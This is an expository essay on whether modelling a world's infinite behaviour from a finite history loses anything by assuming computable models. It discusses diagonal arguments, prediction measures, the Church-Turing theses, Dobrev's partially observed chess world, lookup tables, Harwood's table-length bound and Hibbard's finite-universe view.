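# Modelling a world's infinite behaviour from a finite history, and whether assuming a computable model matters

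## The problem: a finite history and an infinite behaviour

Any modeller of a world, whether a scientist, an animal or a computer program, works from a record that stops at the present. The world will produce some observation in every future situation, and it would have produced one in every past situation that the modeller could have brought about but did not. A model must cover those cases too if it is to be useful for prediction, so it always goes beyond the evidence for it. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. Computer scientists and logicians have stated this problem more precisely, so that one can ask what is lost by considering only models that a computer could run. Most formal work makes that restriction, often in a single line and without argument.

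The usual set-up divides time into steps. At each step an agent acts and then observes something. The *history* is the finite sequence of actions and observations from the agent's birth to the present. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment as a function that takes a history and a newly chosen action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. If we ignore chance for now, the function returns the next observation itself. We call this the world's *behaviour function*. It treats the new action as the last item of the history and has a value for every possible history. Histories can have any length, so the function has infinitely many possible inputs, each of them finite.

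A behaviour function describes a world only from the outside. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, call such a function a transducer and note that it was already known in control theory as a controlled stochastic process and in information theory as a discrete channel with memory. A transducer's output at a given time can depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones.

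### One path through a tree

Suppose a box has a button and a lamp. At each step the agent presses the button or waits, and then the lamp is lit or dark. After three steps the history might be (press, lit), (wait, dark), (press, lit).

All possible histories can be drawn as a tree. Two branches leave the root, one for pressing and one for waiting. Each leads to a fork between lit and dark, each of those four ends leads to another choice between pressing and waiting, and so on without end. A world without chance keeps only one side of every lit-or-dark fork, so its tree branches only where the agent acts. Even this thinner tree has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 places in its first ten steps where the lamp has to be either lit or dark. An agent ten steps old has seen ten of them. *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2012) depicts the agent's life so far as a single path down from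 the root.

Many rules agree with the three steps above. The lamp may be lit exactly when the agent presses, or on odd-numbered steps whatever the agent does, or it may follow the button until step 1,000 and stay dark from then on. Pressing at step four will separate the button rule from the odd-steps rule, but no test before step 1,000 can separate the button rule from the third. The agent also cannot go back to step one and wait, so no future test can show what the lamp would have done then. It would have been dark under the button rule and lit under the odd-steps rule. The agent may reason that the box works the same way at all times, but that is an assumption about the behaviour function that the record does not contain.

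More care or effort would not remove the need to approximate, because the path fixes finitely many values and leaves infinitely many free, some of them ahead and some on branches that the agent passed by. The set-up is rather generous in granting the agent a perfect memory. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* notes that a real agent has access only to its current observations and whatever it has remembered. At the other extreme, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance*, imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any number of different input sequences, over any number of trials. Such a theorist has the whole tree, of which an agent inside a world has only one path.

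### Counting worlds and programs

A program is a finite text of exact instructions. The standard abstract machine for running programs is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape and a finite table of rules for reading, writing and moving along the tape. A function is *computable* if a single program can calculate each of its values in finitely many steps.

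This definition is permissive. It sets no time limit, whereas *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses "feasible" for the much smaller set of functions whose outputs a given machine can deliver when they are due. A program must exist, but nobody has to know it. Computability is also a property of the function, not of a particular program, and every computable function has infinitely many programs. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), gives *x* + *x* and 2*x* as two procedures with identical behaviour.

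All three of the lamp rules above are computable, but a counting argument proves that most behaviour functions are not. One can list the possible histories of the lamp box, shortest first and in alphabetical order within each length. A behaviour function then becomes an endless row of entries, lit or dark, one for each history. Given any list of such rows, one can build a new row that differs from the first row in its first entry, from the second row in its second entry, and so on. The new row differs from every row on the list, so no list can contain all the behaviour functions. This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that builds an object to differ from every member of a list. There are as many behaviour functions as real numbers, a quantity called the continuum. Programs, however, are finite texts, so one can sort them by length and number them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's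 *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) uses the same comparison to show that some real numbers are uncomputable.

If a fair coin flip decided each entry in the row, the probability of getting a computable function would be zero, because there are only countably many computable functions and each has probability zero. But nobody has reason to think that coin flips decided the entries for the actual world, and how few functions are computable has no bearing on which functions real worlds have.

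After any finite history, however long, continuum many behaviour functions agree with everything the agent has seen, including infinitely many computable ones. One computable example is a lookup table that reproduces the record and returns "dark" for every other history. Therefore, no finite history can refute the hypothesis that a world is computable, or establish it by ruling out the alternatives.

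### What counts as a good approximation

If a model cannot match its world exactly, we need to define what makes it good. The agent-foundations page *World model* rejects exact correspondence as a test, because an agent typically could not hold a perfect copy of its world, and calls for some measure of error instead. Several measures are in use, and results that seem contradictory often concern different measures.

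A model *fits the record* if it gives the right observation at every step so far. As the lamp rules show, such a model can still be wrong about the next step.

A method is *eventually always right* if, after some step, it never errs again. The agent may revise its model as the history grows. It gets no sign when it reaches that step, which may be a million steps away. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states this requirement for a *predictor*, a method that gives a probability for each possible next observation after any history. The predictor's probabilities must converge to certainty about what comes next or, where the world involves chance, to the true probabilities.

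The remaining measure is about totals, and it needs a way to score a single prediction. *Log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and infinite for 0. In the lamp history, a predictor that always treats lit and dark as equally likely has a total loss of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits. Another predictor, which starts at even odds and gives increasing probability to the lamp following the button, might give the three observations probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Its total loss is 1 + 0.42 + 0.19 = 1.61 bits. The difference, 1.39 bits, is the even-odds predictor's *regret* relative to the other predictor. Total log loss measures how probable the predictor made the whole history, because adding losses amounts to multiplying probabilities. Here, 1/2 × 3/4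 × 7/8 is about 0.33, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 0.33 is again about 1.6.

A method is good in this sense if its regret relative to each rival, meaning the amount by which its total loss exceeds the rival's, stays below some fixed number of bits however long the history becomes. Such a method can still predict badly if all its rivals do.

Neither being eventually right nor having low regret guarantees the other. A predictor can be right at every step from the fifth onward and still have an infinite total loss because it gave probability 0 to what happened at step four. Sterkenburg notes that we also cannot expect a predictor whose loss stays close to that of every member of some pool to converge to the truth wherever any member does.

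These measures cover only the path the agent actually takes. A model could score perfectly on all of them and still be wrong about every action the agent never tried. Such errors hardly matter to a spectator, but they matter a good deal to an agent that uses the model to choose between actions.

### World, model and method

A computability assumption can be about the world, the model, or the method that picks or weighs models given a history. The reasons for making it differ in each case.

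Computability can be assumed of the world, the model or the method. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumes that the world is computable and represents it by programs. If chance plays a part, the assumption applies to the probabilities instead. The world then follows a *computable measure*, a probability distribution over infinite sequences for which a program can compute the probability of any finite beginning to any precision. A model has to sit inside an agent, so *World model* infers that it will presumably be a computational process, whatever the world outside is like. The method should be computable because a rule that nobody could carry out is of little use.

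One can make some of these assumptions without the others. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers all the programs that could be producing its observations and gives shorter ones more weight. Its candidate worlds are computable and its models are programs, yet AIXI itself is not computable. A computable method, however, implies a computable model. Once the history so far is fixed, the same program produces the method's predictions after every possible continuation, so those predictions form one computable function. The world may still be uncomputable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who quipped that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

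Two claims with nearly the same name are often used as the justification. The original Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward independently in the 1930s, is about mechanical procedures. Such a procedure consists of finitely many exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps. A person can follow it with only pencil, paper and patience, and needs no insight or ingenuity. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that such a procedure can compute. Logicians widely accept it, partly because several very different definitions of mechanical calculation turned out to cover the same functions. Turing thought it could not be proved mathematically.

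The physical Church-Turing thesis, as Copeland and Shagrir word it in *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019), is that a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985.

The original thesis supports assuming a computable method, provided a person or a computer could carry out the method by rule, and it supports assuming the computable models that come with such a method. It does not support assuming a computable world, because a falling stone is not following instructions. That assumption needs the physical thesis or something like it. The agreement among definitions of mechanical calculation does not support it either, because those definitions were all attempts to capture what a human clerk can do.

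It is not known whether the physical thesis is true. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish several strengths of it. The strongest is that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of any physical system's behaviour, which is false if some system can produce random digits without end. They found no evidence that it is false in the actual universe, but thought it premature to call it true. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) adds that each physical theory has its own version of the thesis, and that one version can be true and another false.

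Recent writers disagree about the thesis. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) favours it because there is no known structure that a quantum computer could not in principle generate. (Quantum computers may be much faster than Turing machines at some tasks, but they compute the same functions.) *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that modern physics does not support the thesis, because physics supplies only very incomplete models, nearly all of them suited to artificial or idealised settings. Neither argument is strong. Every finite record agrees with some computable function, so we would expect a lack of known counterexamples whether or not the thesis is true. Evidence against it would have to come indirectly, through a well-tested theory with uncomputable consequences. Gaps in present physics leave the thesis unsupported but do not refute it.

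Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*, takes a more cautious route and assumes computability only for laboratory protocols that are finitely specified and reproducible and have a stopping rule. That may be enough for measuring how well a salt dissolves, but it does not cover a life, which happens once. Nobody can return the lamp box to its state at step one to see what waiting would have done.

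If the physical thesis is true, a program could compute the world's behaviour one value at a time. That might still not be enough to answer questions about the whole infinite future. Copeland and Shagrir give the example of the universal Turing machine. Each of its moves is computable, but no program can work out in general whether it will ever halt. Similarly, an agent might have a correct program for its world but no general way to find out whether the lamp will ever light again.

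A modeller thus has good grounds for expecting its own methods to be computable, but no comparable assurance about the world it applies them to. In each of the nine cases that follow, the modeller has a finite history of an infinite behaviour. The question is what it loses by assuming computability, and whether giving up the assumption would recover any of that loss.

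## A chess world seen one square at a time

Dimiter Dobrev, a mathematician at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, has worked on almost exactly this problem. His main example, described in *Language for Description of Worlds* (2020), is a chess world in which the agent sees only one square at a time. The agent can move its view one square left, right, forward or back, lift the piece on the square it sees, and put down a lifted piece. These six actions are enough to play chess. In the simplest version, the agent plays both sides and turns the board round after each move, so it doesn't have to account for an opponent.

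The agent is not told that there is a board. It receives only a stream of symbols. *Language for Description of Worlds. Part 2* (Dobrev, 2023) describes the computer version, in which only four different symbols appear. A white knight therefore has no symbol of its own, and the agent has to keep its eye on the square for several steps to recognise the knight from the pattern of symbols. The agent also has only four action symbols for six actions, so the steps repeat in threes, with one for moving the eye sideways, one for moving it forward or back, and one for lifting or dropping a piece. The agent has to discover this cycle too.

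Dobrev gives the agent no goal. He wants to answer "What's going on?" before "What should I do?" because he assumes that an agent that understands its world can plan for any goal it later receives.

### The world's states and the agent's guess at them

Dobrev uses an example to explain why a description of a life should include the states of the world as well as what the agent saw. In one life, the agent walks past a pot full of gold coins without opening it. In another, the pot is empty. The agent sees the same things in both lives, but has a chance of getting rich only in the first.

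Dobrev (2023), in *Description of the Internal State of the World*, accordingly builds a model from a set of internal states *S*, a current state *s* that belongs to *S*, and a function *g*. The function takes a state and an action and returns an observation and a new state. If the agent took action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ and then observed *o*ᵢ, the model has to satisfy

*g*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) = (*o*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁)

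at every step of the life so far. In the single-player chess world a state includes the position on the board, the place of the eye and the piece in the agent's hand, if any. The rules of chess and the mechanics of the eye make up *g*.

The agent has access to neither *S* nor *g*. *Description of the Hidden State of the World* (Dobrev, 2024) names the substitutes it can have. The set *S*′ consists of imagined states, which the agent chooses and may later replace. The function *g*′ approximates *g*, and an imagined current state approximates the real one. The agent's memory consists of *g*′ and the imagined current state.

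Hidden states do not widen the range of worlds one can describe. Running *g* from a starting state along every possible sequence of actions yields a behaviour function, and any behaviour function can be turned into a *g* by treating each history as a state. Dobrev's colleague Anton Zinoviev asked him whether one could skip the states and approximate the behaviour function directly. Dobrev answered that it depends on the experience available. Chess games all begin from the same position, so the records of many games form a tree with many branches, which gives evidence of how the world responds to different moves at the same point. A life that does not divide into games is a single path with no branches, and the function's input is then everything that has happened to the agent. A good state compresses that input by keeping only what matters for the future.

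### An accurate model of any life

It is easy to find a model that never errs, such as one in which *S* contains a single state and every observation is possible after every action. Here *g* must be a relation, which may allow several outcomes, rather than a function. Dobrev calls this explanation useless because it rules nothing out.

One might hope that a model which always commits itself to one observation would have to contain some knowledge of the world. Dobrev's next construction shows that it need not. Let the states be all the finite sequences of actions, so that the state at any moment is simply the list of what the agent has done. The lamp box from the previous section makes a small example. The agent pressed, waited and pressed, and saw lit, dark and lit. The life passes through the states "nothing yet", P, PW and PWP, where P stands for pressing and W for waiting. The record fixes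 three values of *g*:

- in "nothing yet", pressing gives lit and leads to P;
- in P, waiting gives dark and leads to PW;
- in PW, pressing gives lit and leads to PWP.

Everywhere else, the next state is again the old sequence with the new action added at the end, but the observation can be anything. Any choice of observations gives a complete model that agrees with the whole life. The model is also accurate in both directions, because a state and an action determine the next state, and deleting the last action recovers the previous state.

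Three values are fixed and infinitely many are free, so, as in the previous section, the life has continuum many explanations, countably many of them computable. Dobrev adds that one of the computable explanations is the simplest. Identifying it requires choosing a programming language and a rule for breaking ties, after which one can take the explanation with the shortest program.

In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2022) treats rival descriptions of the hidden state as hypotheses and proposes to find the correct one by experiment. But experiments only lengthen a finite history and can never rule out all the hypotheses but one, so choosing between them also requires a preference for simple explanations. Dobrev adopts this preference, known as Occam's razor.

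Dobrev objects that the states in this construction are empty. After five hundred actions in the chess world, the state is the string of those actions, with no board, no knight and no indication of whose turn it is. Any world with the same actions would have the same set of states, so he says that the states contain nothing specific to the world and that all of its complexity is in *g*. The same thing happens if the agent numbers the moments of its life and uses the number as the state. He would prefer a simpler *g*, with the complexity in the description of the current state, where an agent could use it.

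### What Event-Driven models add

At the other extreme, one could write out every real state of the chess world. There are about 10⁴⁵ positions, and the eye can be on any of 64 squares in each. Such a table would be far too large to store, but Dobrev sees a worse problem in having the agent learn it entry by entry from its own life.

He instead describes the state through many small partial models, which he calls Event-Driven models. Each is a graph whose arrows are labelled with events. The model stays in one state until one of its events occurs, then follows the matching arrow. The days of the week form an Event-Driven model with seven states, and midnight moves it from one state to the next. Such a model divides the unknown set *S* into a few classes and tracks which class the world is in. When several models run at once, the agent's idea of the present becomes a list, such as Wednesday,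 hot and hungry.

A model also needs what Dobrev calls a trace, something that happens more or less often in some of its states than in others. Without a trace, the states would all look alike and there would be no reason to distinguish them. For example, the model that records which column the eye is in has eight states in a row, and the events "left" and "right" move it from one state to the next. Its trace is that "left" is impossible in the first column and "right" is impossible in the last. An agent could discover this the way a person in a dark room discovers its width, by bumping into the walls. A similar model records the row. Combining the two gives 64 states, one for each square, and the chess pieces become a moving trace, an array of 64 cells whose contents change during the game.

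Dobrev's program describes the whole single-player world with 24 Event-Driven models of around a dozen states each. Five are general patterns like the column model, nine describe how the pieces move, and ten describe the patterns by which the agent can recognise the pieces. Two arrays and six simple rules complete the description. A person can read it in an afternoon, whereas a table describing the same world would have nearly 10⁴⁷ rows.

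But a person wrote the description. Dobrev acknowledges this and maintains that a machine could find the same description by searching, module by module. The program does not demonstrate that, because it starts from the finished description and uses it to run the chess world while the agent inside plays at random. Event-Driven models clearly make a description shorter and easier to change one piece at a time, which would plausibly help a search. It is an open question how much experience an agent would need to find the 24 models.

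A later version, in *AI That Thinks in Its Mind* (2025), makes the agent's task harder by having it play blind. The agent names two squares, then learns whether its move was legal and, if it has an opponent, the opponent's reply. It no longer has an eye, so it isn't "at" any square, and the board becomes what the paper calls an abstract model. The agent can still test a position it never sees. If it tries to move a piece from a square and isn't told that none of its pieces is there, it learns that one is.

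### Why the search is among computable functions

Once the agent has numbered its imagined states, actions and observations, *g*′ becomes a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, and there are uncountably many such functions. Dobrev reasons that because the agent is looking for a description of *g*′, it has to search some countable set of describable functions, and that the computable functions are the most suitable such set. He cites Marcus Hutter's work on AIXI and an earlier paper by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado as examples of the same choice.

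This assumption is about the model and implies nothing about the world, whose computability Dobrev regards as a philosophical question. The argument supports only a countable set of descriptions, and many countable sets include all the computable functions and others besides. The functions definable by a formula of arithmetic are also countable, and most of those that mathematicians use to illustrate uncomputability are easy to write down. Computable functions have the advantage that an agent can run them, both to check them against its record and to predict. However, no program can list only programs that halt on every input and still cover every computable function, because a diagonal argument would produce a computable function missing from the list. A search through all programs will therefore meet some that run forever without giving an output.

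Dobrev accepts those programs in *AI that thinks in its mind*, a Bulgarian draft of the 2025 paper. He writes that most authors make a large compromise by requiring a computable function with a value for every input. He prefers the smaller compromise of allowing functions that have no value for some inputs.

A world with a computable rule can still be uncomputable. For example, an agent might move along an endless tape that is already full of symbols. The rule is trivial, since each step moves the agent one cell and reports the symbol there. Apart from the rule, the world consists only of its starting state, which is the contents of the tape. There are continuum many possible contents, and if the contents are uncomputable, so is the behaviour function. Dobrev lets the agent describe such a tape partially, such as by giving the first ten symbols and marking the rest "unknown".

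He then gives three reasons for going beyond computable functions. The first is chance, which he represents by letting *g*′ consult a die. *How does the AI understand what's going on* (Dobrev, 2018) had already shown how to replace the die with a deterministic but uncomputable function. The second is other agents, whom he treats as black boxes because their inner workings are too complicated to describe. The third concerns rules about what is possible, and would apply even in a world without chance or other agents.

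### Rules that depend on whether something can be done

A chess player may not make a move that leaves their own king open to capture. Dobrev states this rule in terms of algorithms, by which he means any sequence of events that follows a pattern. The algorithm here is to switch sides, lift an enemy piece and take the king with it. If this algorithm can be executed, the move was illegal. The agent cannot switch sides in this version of the game, and no opponent will take the king, because the rules forbid the move that would allow it. So what the agent observes depends on a branch of the tree that no life will follow.

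In chess this causes no difficulty. A move is a pair of squares, so there are at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 candidates for the capture, and a program can try them all. Dobrev agrees that the rule is decidable here, but his point is about the general case, in which the algorithm may be an arbitrary Turing machine. Deciding whether it has an execution is then the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops, which no program can solve in general. Whether an execution exists is only *semi-decidable*, meaning that a program can confirm there is one by finding it, but may search forever if there is none.

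Such a rule makes a world uncomputable only if new cases of a hard question keep arising without limit and the world's observations depend on the answers. A single case is not enough. Suppose a lamp is always lit if one particular program eventually stops, and always dark if it does not. Either "always lit" or "always dark" is a correct program for this lamp, so its behaviour is computable even if nobody ever learns which program is right. A world with finitely many states is also computable, since a finite table can hold all the answers. An endless tape on which the agent could write any program would provide unlimited cases, but a chessboard has only finitely many positions.

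Dobrev says that an agent would use a rule of this kind in one direction only. People similarly treat a statement as true if they have found a proof of it, and conclude nothing from the rule if they haven't. This is sensible, but it makes the agent's predictions computable again. An agent that searches for an execution for a million steps and then stops is following an ordinary program. Although the rule in its memory is uncomputable, it makes its predictions using a computable approximation to that rule.

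The one-directional policy also fails for one of Dobrev's own rules. *AI That Thinks in Its Mind* includes the rule that a move is bad if no execution of the piece's movement algorithm would produce it. To apply this rule, the agent has to know that no such execution exists, and in general no amount of searching can establish that. The paper openly uses this negation of a semi-decidable condition, on the ground that it describes the world correctly. That may well be true, but an agent could then have a correct description from which it cannot derive the prediction it needs. In chess, the problem again disappears because the agent can check every case.

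Dobrev also argues that even in a computable world, an agent deciding whether to take a path will naturally ask whether the path ever ends, which is a semi-decidable question. Like the question of whether the lamp will ever light again, it arises when the agent plans, and the model that supplies the next observation can remain computable.

By the end of the 2024 paper, Dobrev has moved a long way in the opposite direction. He writes that an agent whose *g*′ could be any computable function would suffer from fainting fits, because it would freeze whenever a calculation took too long. He therefore limits the time for each step. Longer calculations go to helper programs that run alongside, and their answers count as "unknown" until they arrive, perhaps many steps later. Apart from dice and other agents, everything in this design is computable. Rules about what can be done are therefore a reason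 to write models in a richer language, but they do not provide a case in which the agent predicts better by using something no program could compute.

### How close is close to the best policy?

Dobrev does bring in goals when he defines artificial intelligence, and the uncomputable element is more central there. In *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition*, Dobrev (2022) identifies a best-performing policy, where a policy is a way of choosing actions after every history. He takes the worlds up to some bound on complexity that agree with the life so far, finds what would do best on average across them, and lets the bound grow without limit. The resulting policy is well defined but uncomputable. He defines AI as any computable policy "sufficiently proximal" to it.

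Dobrev measures the distance between policies by their expected grades. A grade is an infinite list of numbers, starting with the long-run success of the life, between −1 and 1, followed by the reward at each step. To compare two policies, he subtracts one list from the other and adds up the differences, giving each difference half the weight of the one before. The policies are within ε of each other if the running total always stays strictly between −ε and ε. Dobrev defines this distance precisely but does not say how small ε must be for a policy to count as AI. Zahariev, who reviewed the thesis in 2024, asked for a formal definition of "sufficiently close" for the best strategy. Soskova, a logician on the same jury, wanted more mathematical rigour in general.

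If only the rewards count, it is easy to prove that some computable policy comes close to the best one. Because the weights halve at each step, all the rewards after the tenth can change the total by at most 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A finite table could copy the best policy's first ten actions and do anything afterwards, and its total would be within that amount of the best policy's. But the list starts with long-run success at full weight, and ten good steps may contribute nothing to that. Dobrev does not prove that a computable policy comes close on the whole list, which would require dealing with the entire future.

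Dobrev instead offers a program that looks for the simplest machines that reproduce the life so far within a time limit, uses them to look *h* steps ahead, and picks an action with the best prospects. His Statement 1 is that for large enough *h* this program comes as close as we like to the best policy. He writes that he cannot prove it, but he believes it because a larger *h* improves the plan for worlds of the complexity under consideration, and because this complexity will rise as the life grows longer.

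This reasoning has a problem at the start of the agent's life. A new agent's record fits the simplest machines, so the program plans only for those, however large *h* is, while the best policy takes account of worlds of every complexity from the start. The program may therefore take an early action that is harmless in the simplest worlds but fatal in many others, and what it learns later will not help. The definition therefore assumes closeness, and that assumption is doubtful for worlds where mistakes can be permanent.

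Dobrev also conjectures that the definition of intelligence does not depend on the language for describing worlds. Deterministic programs, programs with dice and programs with other agents would all lead to the same best policy, and would differ only in how efficiently an agent could approach it. He has not proved this either, and suspects that, like the Church-Turing thesis, it cannot be proved.

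## A lookup table that fits everything so far

Dobrev in effect described a lookup table when he let the list of past actions serve as the state of the world. A lookup table is a program that stores answers and fetches them on request, which programmers use to save time. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a program that often needs the product of two numbers between 1 and 100. Instead of multiplying each time, it can look up the answer among all 10,000 products, stored in advance. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) says that enough memory can reduce the computing to a minimum.

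Tables are also the best argument that a modeller loses nothing by considering only computable models. A table can reproduce any finite record, as we have seen, and we can prove more than that.

### Every behaviour has computable neighbours

A world with finitely many possible actions and observations has a behaviour function *f*, which may or may not be computable. For every number *n*, some computable function agrees with *f* for the first *n* steps, whatever the agent does in them.

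Only finitely many histories have *n* steps or fewer, so a table can store the value of *f* for each of them and return "dark" for every longer history. The resulting function is computable and agrees with *f* for *n* steps.

Mathematicians call this property *density*. Fractions are dense among the real numbers because every interval around a real number, however narrow, contains a fraction. π is not a fraction, but 3.14 is close to it and 3.14159 is closer. Similarly, two behaviour functions are close if they agree for a long time. We can define the distance between them as 1/2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps for which they agree under every choice of actions. Then there are computable functions as close as we like to any behaviour function.

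Uncomputable functions are dense too. If we replace the first *n* values of any uncomputable function with those of *f*, the result is still uncomputable, because anyone with a program for it could correct those finitely many values and get a program for the original. So no finite record can rule out either kind of function.

### Tables that converge to anything

Let *T*ₙ be the table that stores the first *n* steps of *f* for every choice of actions. As *n* grows, these tables converge to *f* value by value. Suppose we want to know what the lamp would do at step five if the agent pressed, waited, pressed, waited and waited. The tables *T*₁ to *T*₄ return "dark", which may be wrong. *T*₅ and every later table contain the correct value. In general, every table from *T*ₖ onward is correct about step *k*.

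Computable functions can converge to an uncomputable one. Each table has its own program, but if *f* is uncomputable, no single program can produce all the tables in order. Otherwise, we could compute *f* at any step *k* by generating *T*ₖ and looking up the value. A modeller doesn't need such a program if the entries come from observing the world.

A spectator only watches, so there is just one sequence of observations, and tables made from longer and longer records converge to the whole of it. An agent's tables converge to the right values only on the path it took. For every branch it didn't take, they return "dark" forever, whatever the lamp would have done there.

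### The next step

Even on the path, convergence does not guarantee correct predictions. Suppose the lamp is always lit. After ten steps the agent's table has ten correct entries and returns its default, "dark", for step eleven. The lamp is lit, the agent adds an eleventh entry, and the new table returns "dark" for step twelve. The agent's prediction is wrong at every step, even though its tables converge to the truth. Changing the default to "lit" would fix this, but the agent would then be wrong at every step if the lamp were always dark.

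The problem goes beyond the choice of default. Any computable function that fits the record so far can be changed by reversing its output for pressing the button at the next step. The new function is also computable and still fits the record, and reversing the same output again restores the original. So the computable functions that fit the record form infinitely many pairs, each with one function that predicts "lit" and one that predicts "dark".

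So an agent that becomes certain its world is computable learns nothing about the next step. It needs some other reason to choose between continuations, such as a preference for simple programs.

### How long a table has to be

Alfred Harwood (2025), in *ruling out lookup tables*, uses program length to test whether a program calculates a function or looks up the answers. A black box might take in strings of bits, put out other strings, and match a known function on every input tried so far. Trying more inputs can never settle which kind of program is inside, because a table can reproduce any finite set of results. Knowing the program's length may help, because a table has to get longer with every new input it handles, while a program that adds 1 to its input has a fixed length.

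Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input and each output and searches through the list. The representations can be in code, so the question is how short the best code can be. Suppose the table has *m* cells, half of them for inputs and half for outputs. If the *i*-th distinct string appears in *n*ᵢ cells and its codeword is *l*ᵢ bits long, the table takes up

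*L* = Σ *n*ᵢ*l*ᵢ bits.

The codewords cannot all be short, because the program has to recognise where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses this limit as Σ 2^(−*l*ᵢ) ≤ 1. It works like a budget, in which a one-bit codeword uses up half and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter. Minimising *L* within the budget gives *l*ᵢ = log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ), so the strings that appear most often get the shortest codewords. The smallest possible table then has length

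*L*min = Σ *n*ᵢ log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ).

This is *m* times the entropy of the table's contents, where entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify what is in a randomly chosen cell. The program also needs instructions for decoding and searching, so it must be longer still.

In Harwood's example, the box seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string, and the program inside is a million bits long. If the test inputs and their outputs are all different, each string appears in one cell and the formula becomes *m* log₂ *m*. That reaches a million when *m* is about 63,000, or about 31,500 inputs with their outputs. If the box answers more inputs than that correctly, it cannot be using a lookup table.

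Harwood adds that the box might still be calculating a different function from the one we have in mind, one that agrees with it on everything we tried. For example, the lamp rule that changes at step 1,000 would look the same as the plain button rule in any shorter test. So even when the bound rules out a lookup table, the program can still be wrong about the next step.

Whether the bound applies also depends on what counts as a table. One commenter asked about programs that first reduce the input, for example to its last digit, and look up only the result. Harwood agreed that these can be shorter than the bound, and counted them as doing some real calculation. A plain ordered list can also be shorter. We could store what the lamp does in its first ten steps, under every choice of actions, by writing down the 2,046 outcomes in a fixed order, at one bit each. Harwood's formula gives about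 28,600 bits if half the outcomes are "lit", because it also counts the bits needed to store the action sequences. Most people would call the ordered list a lookup table, but it doesn't meet Harwood's definition because it omits the inputs. The list still grows with every new case, so it differs from a rule, but the exact bound applies only to tables that store their inputs.

An agent can measure the length of its own model, so it can apply this kind of test to itself. A model as long as the record may be just a copy, but a much shorter one must use some regularity in the record. *Model-based Utility Functions* makes the related point that models in table form express repetition poorly, and that shorter programs are more likely to generalise to new observations. The claim about generalisation needs an assumption about the world, because a regularity may not continue.

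### If only finitely much will ever happen

All of this assumes that the world's behaviour never ends. One might object that no agent lives forever, so only a finite part of the behaviour function will ever matter. On this view, since every finite part is computable, it makes no practical difference whether we assume a computable model.

Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, defends a version of this view on physical grounds. He blames infinite sets for difficulties such as the uncomputability of AIXI, which would be computable if its candidate programs ran on finite tapes. He thinks they are unnecessary because the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, a figure he takes from Seth Lloyd. The limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so 10¹²⁴ bits will be enough for a trillion years. Hibbard would accept a much larger limit as long as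 it is finite.

He therefore models the world with programs that have a fixed amount of memory and can draw random numbers. He scores each program by multiplying the probability it gives to the history by 2^(−length), and uses the program with the highest score as the model.

A lookup table makes this search finite. Suppose a program that stores the observations is 100 bits long. It gives the history a probability of 1, so its score is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A program of 101 bits or more cannot score above 2⁻¹⁰¹, so the highest-scoring program must be one of the finitely many programs of at most 100 bits. Hibbard concedes that the search is impractical, because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the history. But his method is computable, unlike AIXI.

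But a table needs only finite memory, so Hibbard's programs can reproduce any record. Programs that reproduce the same record can still disagree about the next step, with some predicting "lit" and others "dark". The choice between them depends on the factor that favours short programs, not on the memory limit, and someone who believed in infinite sets could use the same factor.

A finite world also doesn't guarantee that the true program will score highest. Suppose that a lamp box has one chance in a thousand of breaking at the start, and otherwise follows the button. If it breaks, the lamp stays dark, and the program "always dark" will always score higher than the true one, because it is shorter and makes the record at least as probable. Hibbard shows that this can happen when a world passes through early states to which it never returns. Here the mistake doesn't harm prediction, because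 the broken lamp will stay dark.

Lloyd's limit does not make the future finite either. It rises as the universe ages, so it covers any finite period but not all of time. I don't think this matters much if nobody plans more than a trillion years ahead. The finite view has a more serious weakness that appears within a single lifetime, which philosophers of mind came across while arguing about people.

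### A conversation stored in advance

In a conversation, the world is the other speaker. The history is everything the two speakers have said so far, and the behaviour function gives the other speaker's next remark.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer could match the outward behaviour of a human mathematician. His argument starts from Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of formal rules for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose thought that human mathematicians can see that such a system is consistent by understanding it.

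Tim Maudlin answered with a lookup table in *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995). Penrose could not follow a question that took 100 millennia to pronounce, so he could answer only finitely many questions, and a computer could store his answer to each. To allow for follow-up questions, Maudlin treats the whole conversation so far as a single question. Scott Aaronson makes the same argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), with a generous limit of 10²⁰ bits per conversation. He concludes that if computers cannot pass for people, computability is not the reason.

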